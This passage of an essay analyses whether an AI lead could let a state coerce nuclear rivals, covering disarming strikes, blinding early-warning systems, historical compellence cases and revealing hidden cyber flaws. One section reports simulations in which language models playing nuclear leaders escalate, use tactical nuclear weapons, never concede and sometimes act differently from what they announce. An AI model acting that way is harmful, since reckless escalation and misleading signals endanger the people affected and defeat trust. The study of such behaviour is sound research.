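Correlation therefore makes a perfect strike much more likely, but also creates a one-in-twenty chance of a catastrophe for the attacker. AI could increase the correlation, because the same model might process the data on every target. The attacker would also have no good way to learn whether the shared flaw exists, because separate tests of each sensor and missile could find nothing wrong. The flaw would appear only against the target's real countermeasures.

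The target's systems can also share flaws. If all its launchers relied on the same software to receive orders, one successful hack might cut them all off. Winter-Levy says states keep several communication systems that run on different frequencies and software, and this risk is a good reason to do so.

An attacker might strike without being certain of destroying every enemy weapon. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy for 80,000 Hours, found it compelling that retaliation with five weapons is very different from retaliation with 300. Winter-Levy said that nuclear specialists disagree about this. Most academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that stopping the rest would hardly matter. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, think that losing two cities is far better than losing 20,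 and that a rival who knows this will take American threats more seriously. If they are right, an AI lead could have some coercive value long before it made a perfect strike possible. Even then, it would be hard to believe that a government would give up two cities to obtain an inspection agreement.

### Whether progress could outrun adaptation

Most of the sceptics' arguments assume that the target has time to respond. Winter-Levy said that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, their forces could be vulnerable for dangerous periods. Something like this happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the United States could not have carried out a successful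 disarming strike.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay circulated on AI forums, gives the fullest reply to the sceptics. It argues that nuclear deterrence survived earlier inventions because they came slowly and each one changed little. It also argues that the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike if it had acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers. On this view, nuclear weapons only give a state time to develop its own AI and better ways to retaliate, which is useless to a state that cannot develop AI.

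The essay then compares possible targets and concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep creating enough uncertainty to make a first strike too risky. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and conventional forces might decay while its nuclear weapons remained. Countries with small arsenals are the most exposed. The premise is therefore weakest for China, the rival that most of these writers have in mind.

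China's recent buildup is some evidence of how quickly it can adapt. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that its arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and might reach 1,000 by 2030. So China added nearly 400 warheads in about the time he thinks the leading country would need to prepare a disarming strike, and it did so before any country had the AI lead he describes. Warheads alone don't protect an arsenal if the attacker can find all the launchers, but netting and dummy trucks, which can help hide launchers, take much less time to produce than warheads. No treaty limits the response either, since New START, the last agreement capping American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Kimball, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026).

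Pimpale's timetable for software already looks too slow. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but the best models now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Design costs may therefore fall sooner than he assumed. Rockets, satellites and underwater drones would still have to be built in factories, and rivals would see them. But, as Winter-Levy pointed out, rivals might not notice if a state used AI only to get more out of intelligence it already collects. Such a breakthrough could leave them exposed, although it would give the state no leverage while it stayed hidden.

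Pimpale's case depends on a rival watching the leader build for two to five years and still failing to respond well enough. His reason for expecting this is that the leader's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent another. That is plausible for electronics and software, but less convincing when the rival is hiding from satellites under netting, which is cheap and already exists. The sceptics' case depends on governments noticing the danger and spending money to counter it, and on leaders refusing to gamble on an untested system. These are political assumptions, and states have sometimes been slow to respond. The sceptics still have the better argument about large arsenals over the next several years, but their argument is much weaker for small arsenals, or if the lead grows by decades' worth of technology in a few months.

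### Blinding a rival

A more limited threat would target only the systems a rival uses to detect an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then confirm it. A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China takes about half an hour to arrive. When American radars came into service in the 1960s, they could give only about 15 minutes' warning because they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. A government has to gather and interpret the evidence, decide what to do and send the order within the warning time.

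A government that loses its early-warning systems cannot tell whether it faces a fault, an accident or the start of a war. In 1967 a solar flare disabled the American warning radars, and for a time American leaders thought the Soviets were jamming them. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so.

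Both incidents ended well, but neither happened under an ultimatum. If a coercer had announced that it could switch off its rival's radars, a solar flare like the one in 1967 would look like the coercer carrying out its threat, and an officer in Petrov's position would have good reason to believe that a reported attack was real. The coercer therefore endangers itself by making the threat, even if it never acts on it.

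Many warning and communication systems also serve ordinary military operations, which James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls entanglement. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he argued that a state might attack such systems only to win a conventional war, and the victim might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear one. American GPS satellites, for example, guide conventional weapons, but Pimpale notes that they also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. In 1997 an American official said that the policy was to confirm an attack "with actual detonations" before retaliating. An enemy that disabled GPS to make American bombs miss would also remove one of the tools that let the United States wait for that confirmation.

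Entanglement may be getting worse. Lin reports that senior American officers have called for seamlessly integrating the command systems for nuclear and conventional forces. In 2024, Russia announced that it might use nuclear weapons once it had reliable information that a massive air and space attack was crossing its border. Tampering by AI-enabled hackers would make a warning system's information less reliable.

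Attacks on a state's nuclear forces do not always lead to nuclear war, even when the state has threatened a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that Moscow had long said a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers in 2025. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in its war with Pakistan the same year, and that war also stayed non-nuclear. But Russia's leaders could still see that no missiles were coming, and an attack on their warning systems would have taken away that reassurance.

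A state that fears being blinded may also change its launch procedures. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) suggest that states may reduce the steps needed to launch a counterattack. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people launch authority, or using "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone stops them at regular intervals. These measures make a blinding attack less useful for disarming the target, but more likely to end in a launch nobody wanted.

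### Threatening to disarm and threatening to raise the risk

A threat to destroy a rival's nuclear forces and a threat to blind its early-warning systems put pressure on the rival in different ways. A coercer that really could destroy those forces could make further threats without much fear for its own cities. Pimpale imagines a leader that builds this ability in public, so that the lead alone makes its rival give in without a fight. A threat to blind the rival leaves its weapons in place and works only by making a nuclear war more likely, which is dangerous for both sides.

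A small calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose each side would lose 10,000 units in a nuclear war. By complying with the demand, the target would lose 30, as in the base case, and the coercer would gain 50. For simplicity, assume the target is sure that the coercer will act if refused and stop if obeyed. If blinding the target adds a 0.4 per cent chance of nuclear war, each side's expected loss is 40. The target would rather comply, and the coercer would rather take the risk than drop the demand.

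The threat works only if the added risk is between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent. Below that range the target prefers to refuse, and above it the coercer would lose more than it could gain. If the demand were worth only 20 to the coercer, no level of risk would work. With equal losses on both sides, the coercer has to value the demand more than the target does, which is Fearon's point about auctions, and the coercer's AI lead does not affect the calculation.

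The lead would matter if it reduced the coercer's own losses. Suppose better strikes and interceptors cut those losses from 10,000 to 1,000. The coercer could then accept an added risk of up to 5 per cent, and the range in which the threat works would be more than twenty times as wide. This is the best argument that partial success against a rival's nuclear forces would bring real leverage. It assumes that the coercer can trust an untestable estimate of its own losses and can keep the risk of war within a few percentage points, although no government has ever known how to measure that risk.

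The target may also mistake an attempt to coerce it by blinding its early-warning systems for the start of a disarming strike, which would probably begin the same way. A government that believes it is about to lose its nuclear weapons has strong reason to fire them first, even if the coercer intended only to frighten it. A coercer that wants concessions from a nuclear-armed state therefore has good reason to leave the warning systems alone and threaten something else.

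## What past military superiority achieved by threats

No state has held an AI lead as large as Aschenbrenner and Pimpale describe, so evidence about what a leading state could extract from a rival has to come from older kinds of superiority. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly. From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States could destroy cities with atomic bombs.

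### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last, and some expected it to win concessions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of an official American history. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, hoped the monopoly would make the Soviets "more manageable".

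Byrnes tried this in London in September 1945, when the wartime allies met to discuss peace treaties. He wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet troops occupied. He made no explicit threat, and seems to have hoped that the bomb would win concessions without one. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, was the one who raised it, asking Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference made little progress, and according to OSTI, Byrnes went home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic tool. In December Stalin agreed to add two opposition politicians to each government, but this did not loosen communist control of either country. By the end of 1948 communist parties also ruled Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

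The Baruch Plan of June 1946 resembles the demand that a rival halt its AI programme and accept inspection. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as controls came into force. According to OSTI, it refused to do so sooner because it was demobilising its army and wanted the bombs to offset Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and kept building its own.

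Baruch did not threaten military action if the Soviet Union refused, so p was close to zero while V was very large. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control of atomic energy. The Truman administration never made that threat, and the Soviet test came sixteen years earlier than Groves had expected.

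Moscow did retreat twice. In 1946 it kept troops in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, then removed them after protests from the United States and the United Nations and an Iranian promise of oil. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no evidence of it. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, although only his opponents had the bomb. The United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but these particular aircraft could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin did not attack the planes supplying the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bombers may have helped to deter an attack on the airlift, but the airlift probably did more to end the blockade.

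The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, with around 30 aircraft able to carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon concluded that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States lost its monopoly before its arsenal grew large enough to decide a war.

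| Constraint | In 1945–49 | For a state with an AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| Few weapons | 13 bombs in mid-1947 | Weaker, because copying software is cheap, though hidden ways into a network can run out |
| Doubtful delivery | About 30 suitable aircraft, flying from distant bases | Still strong, because leaders cannot rehearse a full-scale attack |
| Public opinion | Voters wanted soldiers home, and the forces shrank from 12 million to 1.5 million | Weaker for attacks that need few soldiers, until the target retaliates |
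| Norms | Truman told advisers in 1948 that the bomb killed women and children and was not a military weapon | Weak for cyberattacks, which states already carry out, but strong for a nuclear first strike |
| The target's reply | The Red Army could have overrun western Europe | Strong against any nuclear-armed state |

The last constraint matters most for rivalry between great powers. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but it could still do its opponents enormous harm by other means, as any state with missile submarines can today. Washington never issued an atomic ultimatum to Moscow in these years, so the case is good evidence that superiority won little without an explicit threat, but much poorer evidence about what such a threat would have won.

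### The statistical dispute

Political scientists have looked for a firmer answer by counting cases, but have reached opposite conclusions. For a long time they lacked suitable data. *Militarized Compellent Threats* (Sechser, 2011) found 152 articles in security studies with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, but only four with "compellence" or "compellent". Sechser assembled 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force.

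Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, used these data to test whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They gave fuller results in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. States sometimes made threats jointly, so the 210 episodes include 242 challenger-target pairs. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand voluntarily and the challenger did not have to use force.

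| Success rate of threats | With the nuclear advantage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has them, after adjusting for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Against non-nuclear targets only, after adjusting | 24% | 40% |

After adjustments for conventional strength, the stakes and other influences, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is too small to rule out chance. The finding is therefore not that nuclear weapons hurt, only that they don't help. The numbers are also small, with only ten successful threats by nuclear states. Five more would have raised their success rate to 31 per cent, about the same as that of non-nuclear states.

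Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by arguing that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory or freeing hostages, and that using them as punishment would hurt the coercer far more than most demands are worth. This explanation does not fully apply to AI. If an AI lead gave a state adjustable ways to hurt a rival with little harm to itself, or better ways to take what it wanted by force, it would provide what they think nuclear weapons lack.

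In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied 52 pairs of states from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after allowing for conventional strength. He argues that the superior side expects to lose less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. The earlier calculation about missile defence used the same reasoning.

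The studies disagree partly because they count different events as cases. Kroenig used a long-established database of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, Belgian paratroopers flew to the Congo in American aircraft and rescued hundreds of hostages. The database lists this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, which had denounced the operation, although neither had demanded anything of the other. Studies using such databases tend to count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success. Sechser counts it as a failed threat, because Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to fight.

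Kroenig replied in a blog post that the threats data must be faulty. By his count, having nuclear weapons significantly reduced a challenger's chance of success in 10 of the 29 models in Sechser and Fuhrmann's appendix. He thought this result was absurd because it implied that weakness helps a state coerce others.

Another explanation is that strong states demand more. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and both succeed half the time. Strong states then gain 45 per cent on average and weak states 15 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann have some evidence against this explanation. Only 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of other challengers' demands, and the United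 States failed to free its hostages in Iran in 1979 even though releasing them would have been a small concession for Iran. But demands for territory can differ greatly in size, which those percentages don't measure.

Kroenig's result looks fragile. His 52 pairs come from 20 crises, so they amount to far fewer than 52 independent tests. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, found that the link between superiority and victory did not hold after reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model. *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*, which Kroenig co-wrote for Good Authority, reports that since 1945 nuclear states have tried to compel nuclear-inferior states 49 times and nuclear-superior states never. But 42 of those 49 targets had no nuclear weapons at all, and the number of attempts is weak evidence of how likely they are to succeed.

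Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, think both camps have mostly counted the wrong cases. They looked for cases in which a state threatened nuclear use, openly or through signals such as an alert, to make a rival change the status quo. Only six of the 50 threats by nuclear states that they found in Sechser's data qualified. Their own list has ten such threats since 1945, of which three succeeded. It includes Soviet attempts in 1958 and 1961 to push the Western powers out of Berlin, when the United States had far more warheads, so the claim that no state tries to compel a superior one also depends on how cases are coded. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threat to Britain and France over Suez in 1956 as a success, but Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because the two countries very likely withdrew for other reasons.

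The Soviet Union threatened China twice in 1969, and the second threat was one of the three successes. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and China did not respond as Moscow wanted. In August, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to an attack on the real sites, and China returned to talks about the border. The Soviet Union had a much larger nuclear arsenal than China, but it demanded only that China negotiate.

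According to Downes and Glaser, who published a later version of their explanation as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), a government that expects a nuclear threat and is unwilling to face it will usually stay out of the crisis. Those that enter it anyway are committed, so the balance of weapons no longer predicts who will give way. A surprise threat is different because the target did not account for the weapons when it decided to resist. A sudden AI breakthrough could put a rival in that position. But the only success that Downes and Glaser attribute purely to surprise is Japan's surrender in 1945, which followed years of war, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. They also class Suez and a 1973 American warning to Egypt as surprises, but think neither threat worked.

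Very large leads may have different effects from moderate ones. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, found that superiority is associated with victory when two arsenals are similar in size but brings no advantage when they are very unequal. They argue that a hopelessly inferior state gives in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would threaten its existence, in which case it will raise the risk of nuclear war rather than concede. If so, a state with a decisive AI lead might win modest concessions that no crisis dataset would record, but meet the most resistance to its largest demands. Downes and Glaser doubt that such unrecorded concessions have been important, because large ones would be easy to see and they know of none.

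The statistics do not settle whether superiority helps, but they make it hard to believe that it helps reliably. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls policies based on that belief dangerous.

### Soviet demands on Estonia and Finland in 1939

Most compellent threats fail, even when nuclear weapons are not involved. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union, with about 170 million people, made demands on two much smaller neighbours within weeks of each other. Estonia, with just over one million people, complied, but Finland, with fewer than four million, refused.

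Karl Selter, Estonia's foreign minister, arrived in Moscow on 24 September to sign a trade agreement. Molotov told him that Estonia must also accept a mutual assistance treaty and Soviet military bases, or the Soviet Union would use force. Soviet troops had gathered on the border. Germany had secretly conceded the region to Moscow a month earlier, and no one else could help. Estonia signed on 28 September and let in 25,000 Soviet troops.

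The treaty included an assurance that the bases would not affect Estonia's sovereignty or political system. In June 1940 Moscow sent a second ultimatum, demanding that Estonia form a new government and admit more troops. Estonia could hardly resist with Soviet forces already inside the country, and by August the Soviet Union had annexed it.

Talks with Finland opened on 12 October. Stalin wanted to move the border, which was only 32 kilometres from Leningrad, farther from the city. He also wanted to take several islands and lease a naval base at Hanko. In return he offered a piece of Soviet Karelia about twice as large as the land he was asking for. The Finns offered smaller changes. Some of their leaders thought Stalin was bluffing, and others expected further demands if they yielded. The talks broke down in November, and the Red Army attacked on the 30th.

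Finland fought for over three months and lost about 25,000 dead, while the Soviet Union lost more than 120,000. In March 1940 Finland gave up roughly a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had first requested, but it stayed independent. Stalin took the land by brute force after his threat failed. The Soviet Union was overwhelmingly stronger than both countries, so the size of its lead cannot explain why only one of them complied.

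Conventional superiority is harder to exploit against a nuclear-armed target. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional victory, but that such opportunities will probably be rare. The coercer has to win while showing enough restraint to avoid nuclear escalation, which makes winning less likely. The target can make coercion harder still by adopting a posture that makes early nuclear use more likely. A state with an AI lead would face the same problem if it wanted to use drones or cyberattacks below the nuclear threshold.

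### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Real nuclear crises are too rare to supply much data, so Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated some in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 but a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

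On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear move more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

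Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats between the models, of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent) and held steady or escalated after the other 208. Rivals de-escalated no more often after nuclear moves, which ranged from alerts to strikes (25 per cent of 268). No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, so de-escalating only reduced the fighting.

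These totals are a poor measure of compellence. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the totals mostly reflect how rivals treated one model that often threatened and then held back. The threats Payne quotes are mainly deterrent, such as warnings against a further advance or a nuclear launch. A rival that heeds such a warning by staying where it is is counted in the 73 per cent, alongside rivals that escalated. The 27 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened.

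The findings on superiority are more useful. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear forces but won none, because the rival models had learned that it would show restraint. Molotov's joke to Byrnes reflected a similar judgement. In the games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive, using tactical nuclear weapons in every game, and won 75 per cent. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Even so, the result should worry a coercer who plans to set a deadline, since a player facing certain defeat on the last turn had little reason to hold back.

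Games like these can suggest how a threat might go wrong, but they cannot measure how often governments would give in. The rules rewarded escalation, and the players had no real cities to lose. Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues that found language models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Human leaders also sometimes give in, which the models in these games never did. Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba in 1962, and Estonia's government signed in four days.

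The simulations are better evidence about the advice a government might get if it consulted such a model during a crisis. A leader who asked one of these three models whether to make a concession would probably have heard arguments against it. But all three are now old, and Payne left open whether newer versions would behave the same way.

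## Secrecy and the problem of proving a hidden capability

When Byrnes tried to bargain with Molotov in September 1945, nobody doubted that the American atomic bomb worked, because it had destroyed two cities the month before. A state with an AI lead may have no such proof. Its strongest threats might rest on a software flaw that its rival has not found or a new way of finding the rival's missile launchers, and either could become useless soon after the rival learned of it.

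### Why a hidden capability cannot compel

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for those that may not work at all once an opponent knows about them, because they exploit a weakness that the opponent can repair. A new tank also benefits from secrecy, but it still works after the enemy has heard of it. If the owner of a clandestine capability says nothing, its rivals remain "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power", as a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, puts it. If the owner proves what it can do, they start on countermeasures. It can also claim the capability without proving it, but Green and Long expect rivals to disbelieve the claim. They cite the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general hears about a secret Soviet doomsday machine and dismisses it as a trick.

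In the base case, where H is 100, the target complies when p is 0.6, because (p − q)H is 50 and it loses only 30 by meeting the demand. If doubts about the capability cut p to 0.35, (p − q)H falls to 25 and the target refuses. Doubt also lowers q a little, since a weapon that does not exist cannot hurt a target that complies, but this raises (p − q)H only to about 29, so the target still refuses.

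Doubt about whether the capability works can account for the whole fall in p. If the target thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the coercer would use a working capability, a p of 0.6 means the target is about 86 per cent sure that the capability works, and a p of 0.35 means it is 50 per cent sure. A government that is only 50 per cent sure will therefore refuse even when the claim is true, and may suffer 100 units of harm when it could have conceded 30.

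| What the coercer does | p | H after repairs | (p − q)H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a capability, and the target believes it | 0.6 | 100 | 50 | Complies |
| Claims a capability, and the target doubts it | 0.35 | 100 | 25 | Refuses |
| Proves it, and the target can repair little | 0.7 | 80 | 48 | Complies |
| Proves it, and the target repairs most of the weakness | 0.7 | 30 | 18 | Refuses |

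With p at 0.7, proof works only if more than half of the threatened harm survives the repairs.

### Which capabilities are worth revealing

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states sometimes benefit from revealing clandestine capabilities, especially in long peacetime rivalries. Most scholars had assumed that states have little reason to do so. Green and Long argue that the choice depends partly on how unique the capability is, because losing it matters less if the state has other ways of doing the same job. It also depends on how quickly the opponent is likely to counter the capability.

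Their main example is the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines, which Long described on a podcast from the journal International Security (2021). In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret because it thought tracking gave it unique warning of a major war and expected that the Soviets could easily fix the weakness if they learned of it. Then John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy revealed it. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them, and the United States took years to recover some of its ability to track them.

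By the 1980s, American officials were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines whatever they learned, and admirals openly discussed tracking Soviet submarines in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain", meaning American military and industrial power, and convince them it was too high to climb.

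Two other cases from the 1980s are extreme examples, one of concealment and one of disclosure. According to East German intelligence, an American programme called CANOPY WING could interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Green and Long consider concealment the obvious choice. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

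Long was less hopeful about revealing a capability in a crisis, which is when a coercer would most want to reveal it. The opponent can back down, repair every weakness it has seen and reopen the dispute two years later, so the coercer gains little unless it can lock in the concession. This is a serious obstacle to compellence. A target loses little by granting a concession that is easy to take back, like Iran's in April. It values a province or a working laboratory much more, so the demands that would lock in a gain also have the highest V.

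### Three AI-enabled capabilities

Green and Long's test gives different answers for three capabilities that an AI leader might have.

| Capability | How unique is it? | How easily can the target counter it? | Reveal or conceal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock of software flaws | One flaw is replaceable, but the whole stock may not be | A single flaw quickly, in a well-run network | Reveal a few and hide the rest |
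| A method for locating missile launchers | Probably very | Quickly and cheaply | Conceal |
| A large missile-defence system visible from space | Very | Slowly, but the target has years | The leader can hide only how well it works |

The advice on software flaws depends on how long a flaw stays useful after the target learns of it. In *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, Healey (2023) thinks academics exaggerate how quickly a revealed flaw stops being useful. Developers needed two weeks to fix Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software, and nearly a year later about a quarter of downloads still contained it. With delays like these, a flaw could still be usable when a deadline of a few days expired. But Healey accepts that the best defenders of a narrow target can respond faster. A government that had just received an ultimatum would put its best people on the systems at risk.

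A method for locating launchers resembles submarine tracking in the 1960s. If the target learned of the method, it could respond with netting and decoys. The coercer might try to protect the method by handing over a list of locations without explaining how it got them. But the target could still study what the launchers on the list had in common. It could also see which launchers the coercer had missed and copy whatever had hidden them.

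The owner of a huge missile-defence system has no such choice. Other states would see it being built but would not know how well its software could tell warheads from decoys, and appearances can mislead. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, recalls that Soviet warships looked invincible with their missiles and antennae on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive because they kept their superior missiles inside the hull. A missile shield could likewise frighten a rival more than its performance justified, though the rival would have years to add warheads and decoys.

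The need to prove a capability complicates the argument that an AI lead lets a state compel its rivals. A target would most readily believe in capabilities that take years to build in plain view, but the ones that could appear suddenly are the hardest to prove without losing them.

### Finding flaws faster than the target closes them

Bahrami and colleagues call the cyber version of this dilemma the "signaling paradox" and think AI could largely remove it. The paradox assumes that a state has a fixed supply of exploitable flaws and uses one up each time it reveals one. If an AI system keeps finding more, its owner can reveal some and still pose a threat, because the threat comes from the system's ability to replace them.

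In a hypothetical example, a coercer's AI system finds ten usable flaws a month in a rival's networks, and the rival closes 5 per cent of the open ones each month. The number of open flaws levels off at 200, when the rival is closing ten a month, and those 200 flaws threaten 100 units of harm. The coercer then reveals a few of them, and in response the rival starts closing 20 per cent a month. The number of open flaws falls towards 50 and the threatened harm towards 25. During the fourth month the harm drops below 60, the minimum needed to make the target in the base case comply. To keep it above 60 indefinitely, the coercer would have to find more than 24 flaws a month.

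Replenishing its supply of flaws therefore gives the coercer useful time, even if it finds new ones at a modest rate. But Bahrami and colleagues concede that AI speeds up repairs too. The target also has to believe that the supply will last, and revealing one flaw proves very little about how quickly the coercer finds them. The coercer would have to keep revealing flaws, ideally in software that the target had just repaired, and the defenders would learn something from each one about how the coercer's system searches.

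### Ways to demonstrate a capability

A 2013 RAND report on "brandishing" cyber capabilities suggested that the most obvious way to demonstrate them is to break into a system and leave a calling card, as ClearanceJobs (2013) reported. This shows the target that the coercer can get in, but the coercer probably loses that way in. The coercer also has to hope that whoever finds the card tells the country's leaders.

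Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, propose a quieter method. The coercer privately sends the target's leaders its demand and the details of an unknown flaw in their systems that it has not exploited. The leaders learn how good the coercer is at finding flaws, and may infer that it has others at least as harmful. They also see the coercer give up something that took time and skill to obtain, which is evidence of resolve. Because nobody else knows about the threat, the leaders can give in without public humiliation, which lowers V. The coercer loses the use of the flaw, and perhaps of other tools that depend on the same way in.

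Revealing one flaw is weaker evidence that the coercer has others than it looks, because a state with only one flaw could also reveal it. Suppose the target at first puts the chance that the coercer has a large stock at 30 per cent. If a state with a large stock would certainly reveal a flaw, and a state with only one would do so half the time, seeing a flaw revealed raises the target's estimate only to 46 per cent.

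AI also makes revealing a flaw weaker evidence of resolve, because a state that can easily find more gives up little by revealing one. The coercer therefore cannot easily rely on both an endless supply of flaws and the sacrifice involved in revealing them. Neuman and Poznansky expect their method to win only lesser concessions anyway, noting that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

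A coercer could instead use its capability on a third country while the target watches. The January blackout in Caracas may have served as such a demonstration, intentionally or not. According to RUSI, General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, spoke of "layering different effects" from Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies. American officials told The New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes significant physical damage to at least three substations.

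Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) points out that Venezuela's grid was also exceptionally fragile. A Chinese analyst could conclude that the United States is willing to black out a capital city, but not that it could do the same to Shanghai. CyberScoop warns that calling the raid a purely cyber success could lead people to overestimate what cyber tools can do alone. That might suit a coercer for a while. But an attack puts the coercer's tools at risk, because the victim can study the intrusion and share what it finds. It also harms people who have no part in the dispute.

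Publishing test results is less dangerous. When Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, other governments learned something about American capabilities from a tester that was not making demands. They could reasonably infer that unreleased models were better. The results did not show whether anyone had already entered those governments' power grids, so they are better evidence of general skill than of a specific threat. Publication does not reveal a route into a rival's network, but it shortens the leader's head start, because rivals learn what is possible and have more reason to hurry. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the related risk that technology will spread.

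A vague boast puts the capability at even less risk, but the target also learns less from it. As president, Joe Biden said that Vladimir Putin knew the United States had significant cyber capability but "does not know exactly what it is". Putin learned nothing from this that would help him repair vulnerabilities or estimate H.

The most promising approach may be to show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union see that stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. A state might try the same with an AI-enabled capability, although investigators with good AI would be harder to mislead.

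### Bluffs and exaggerated claims

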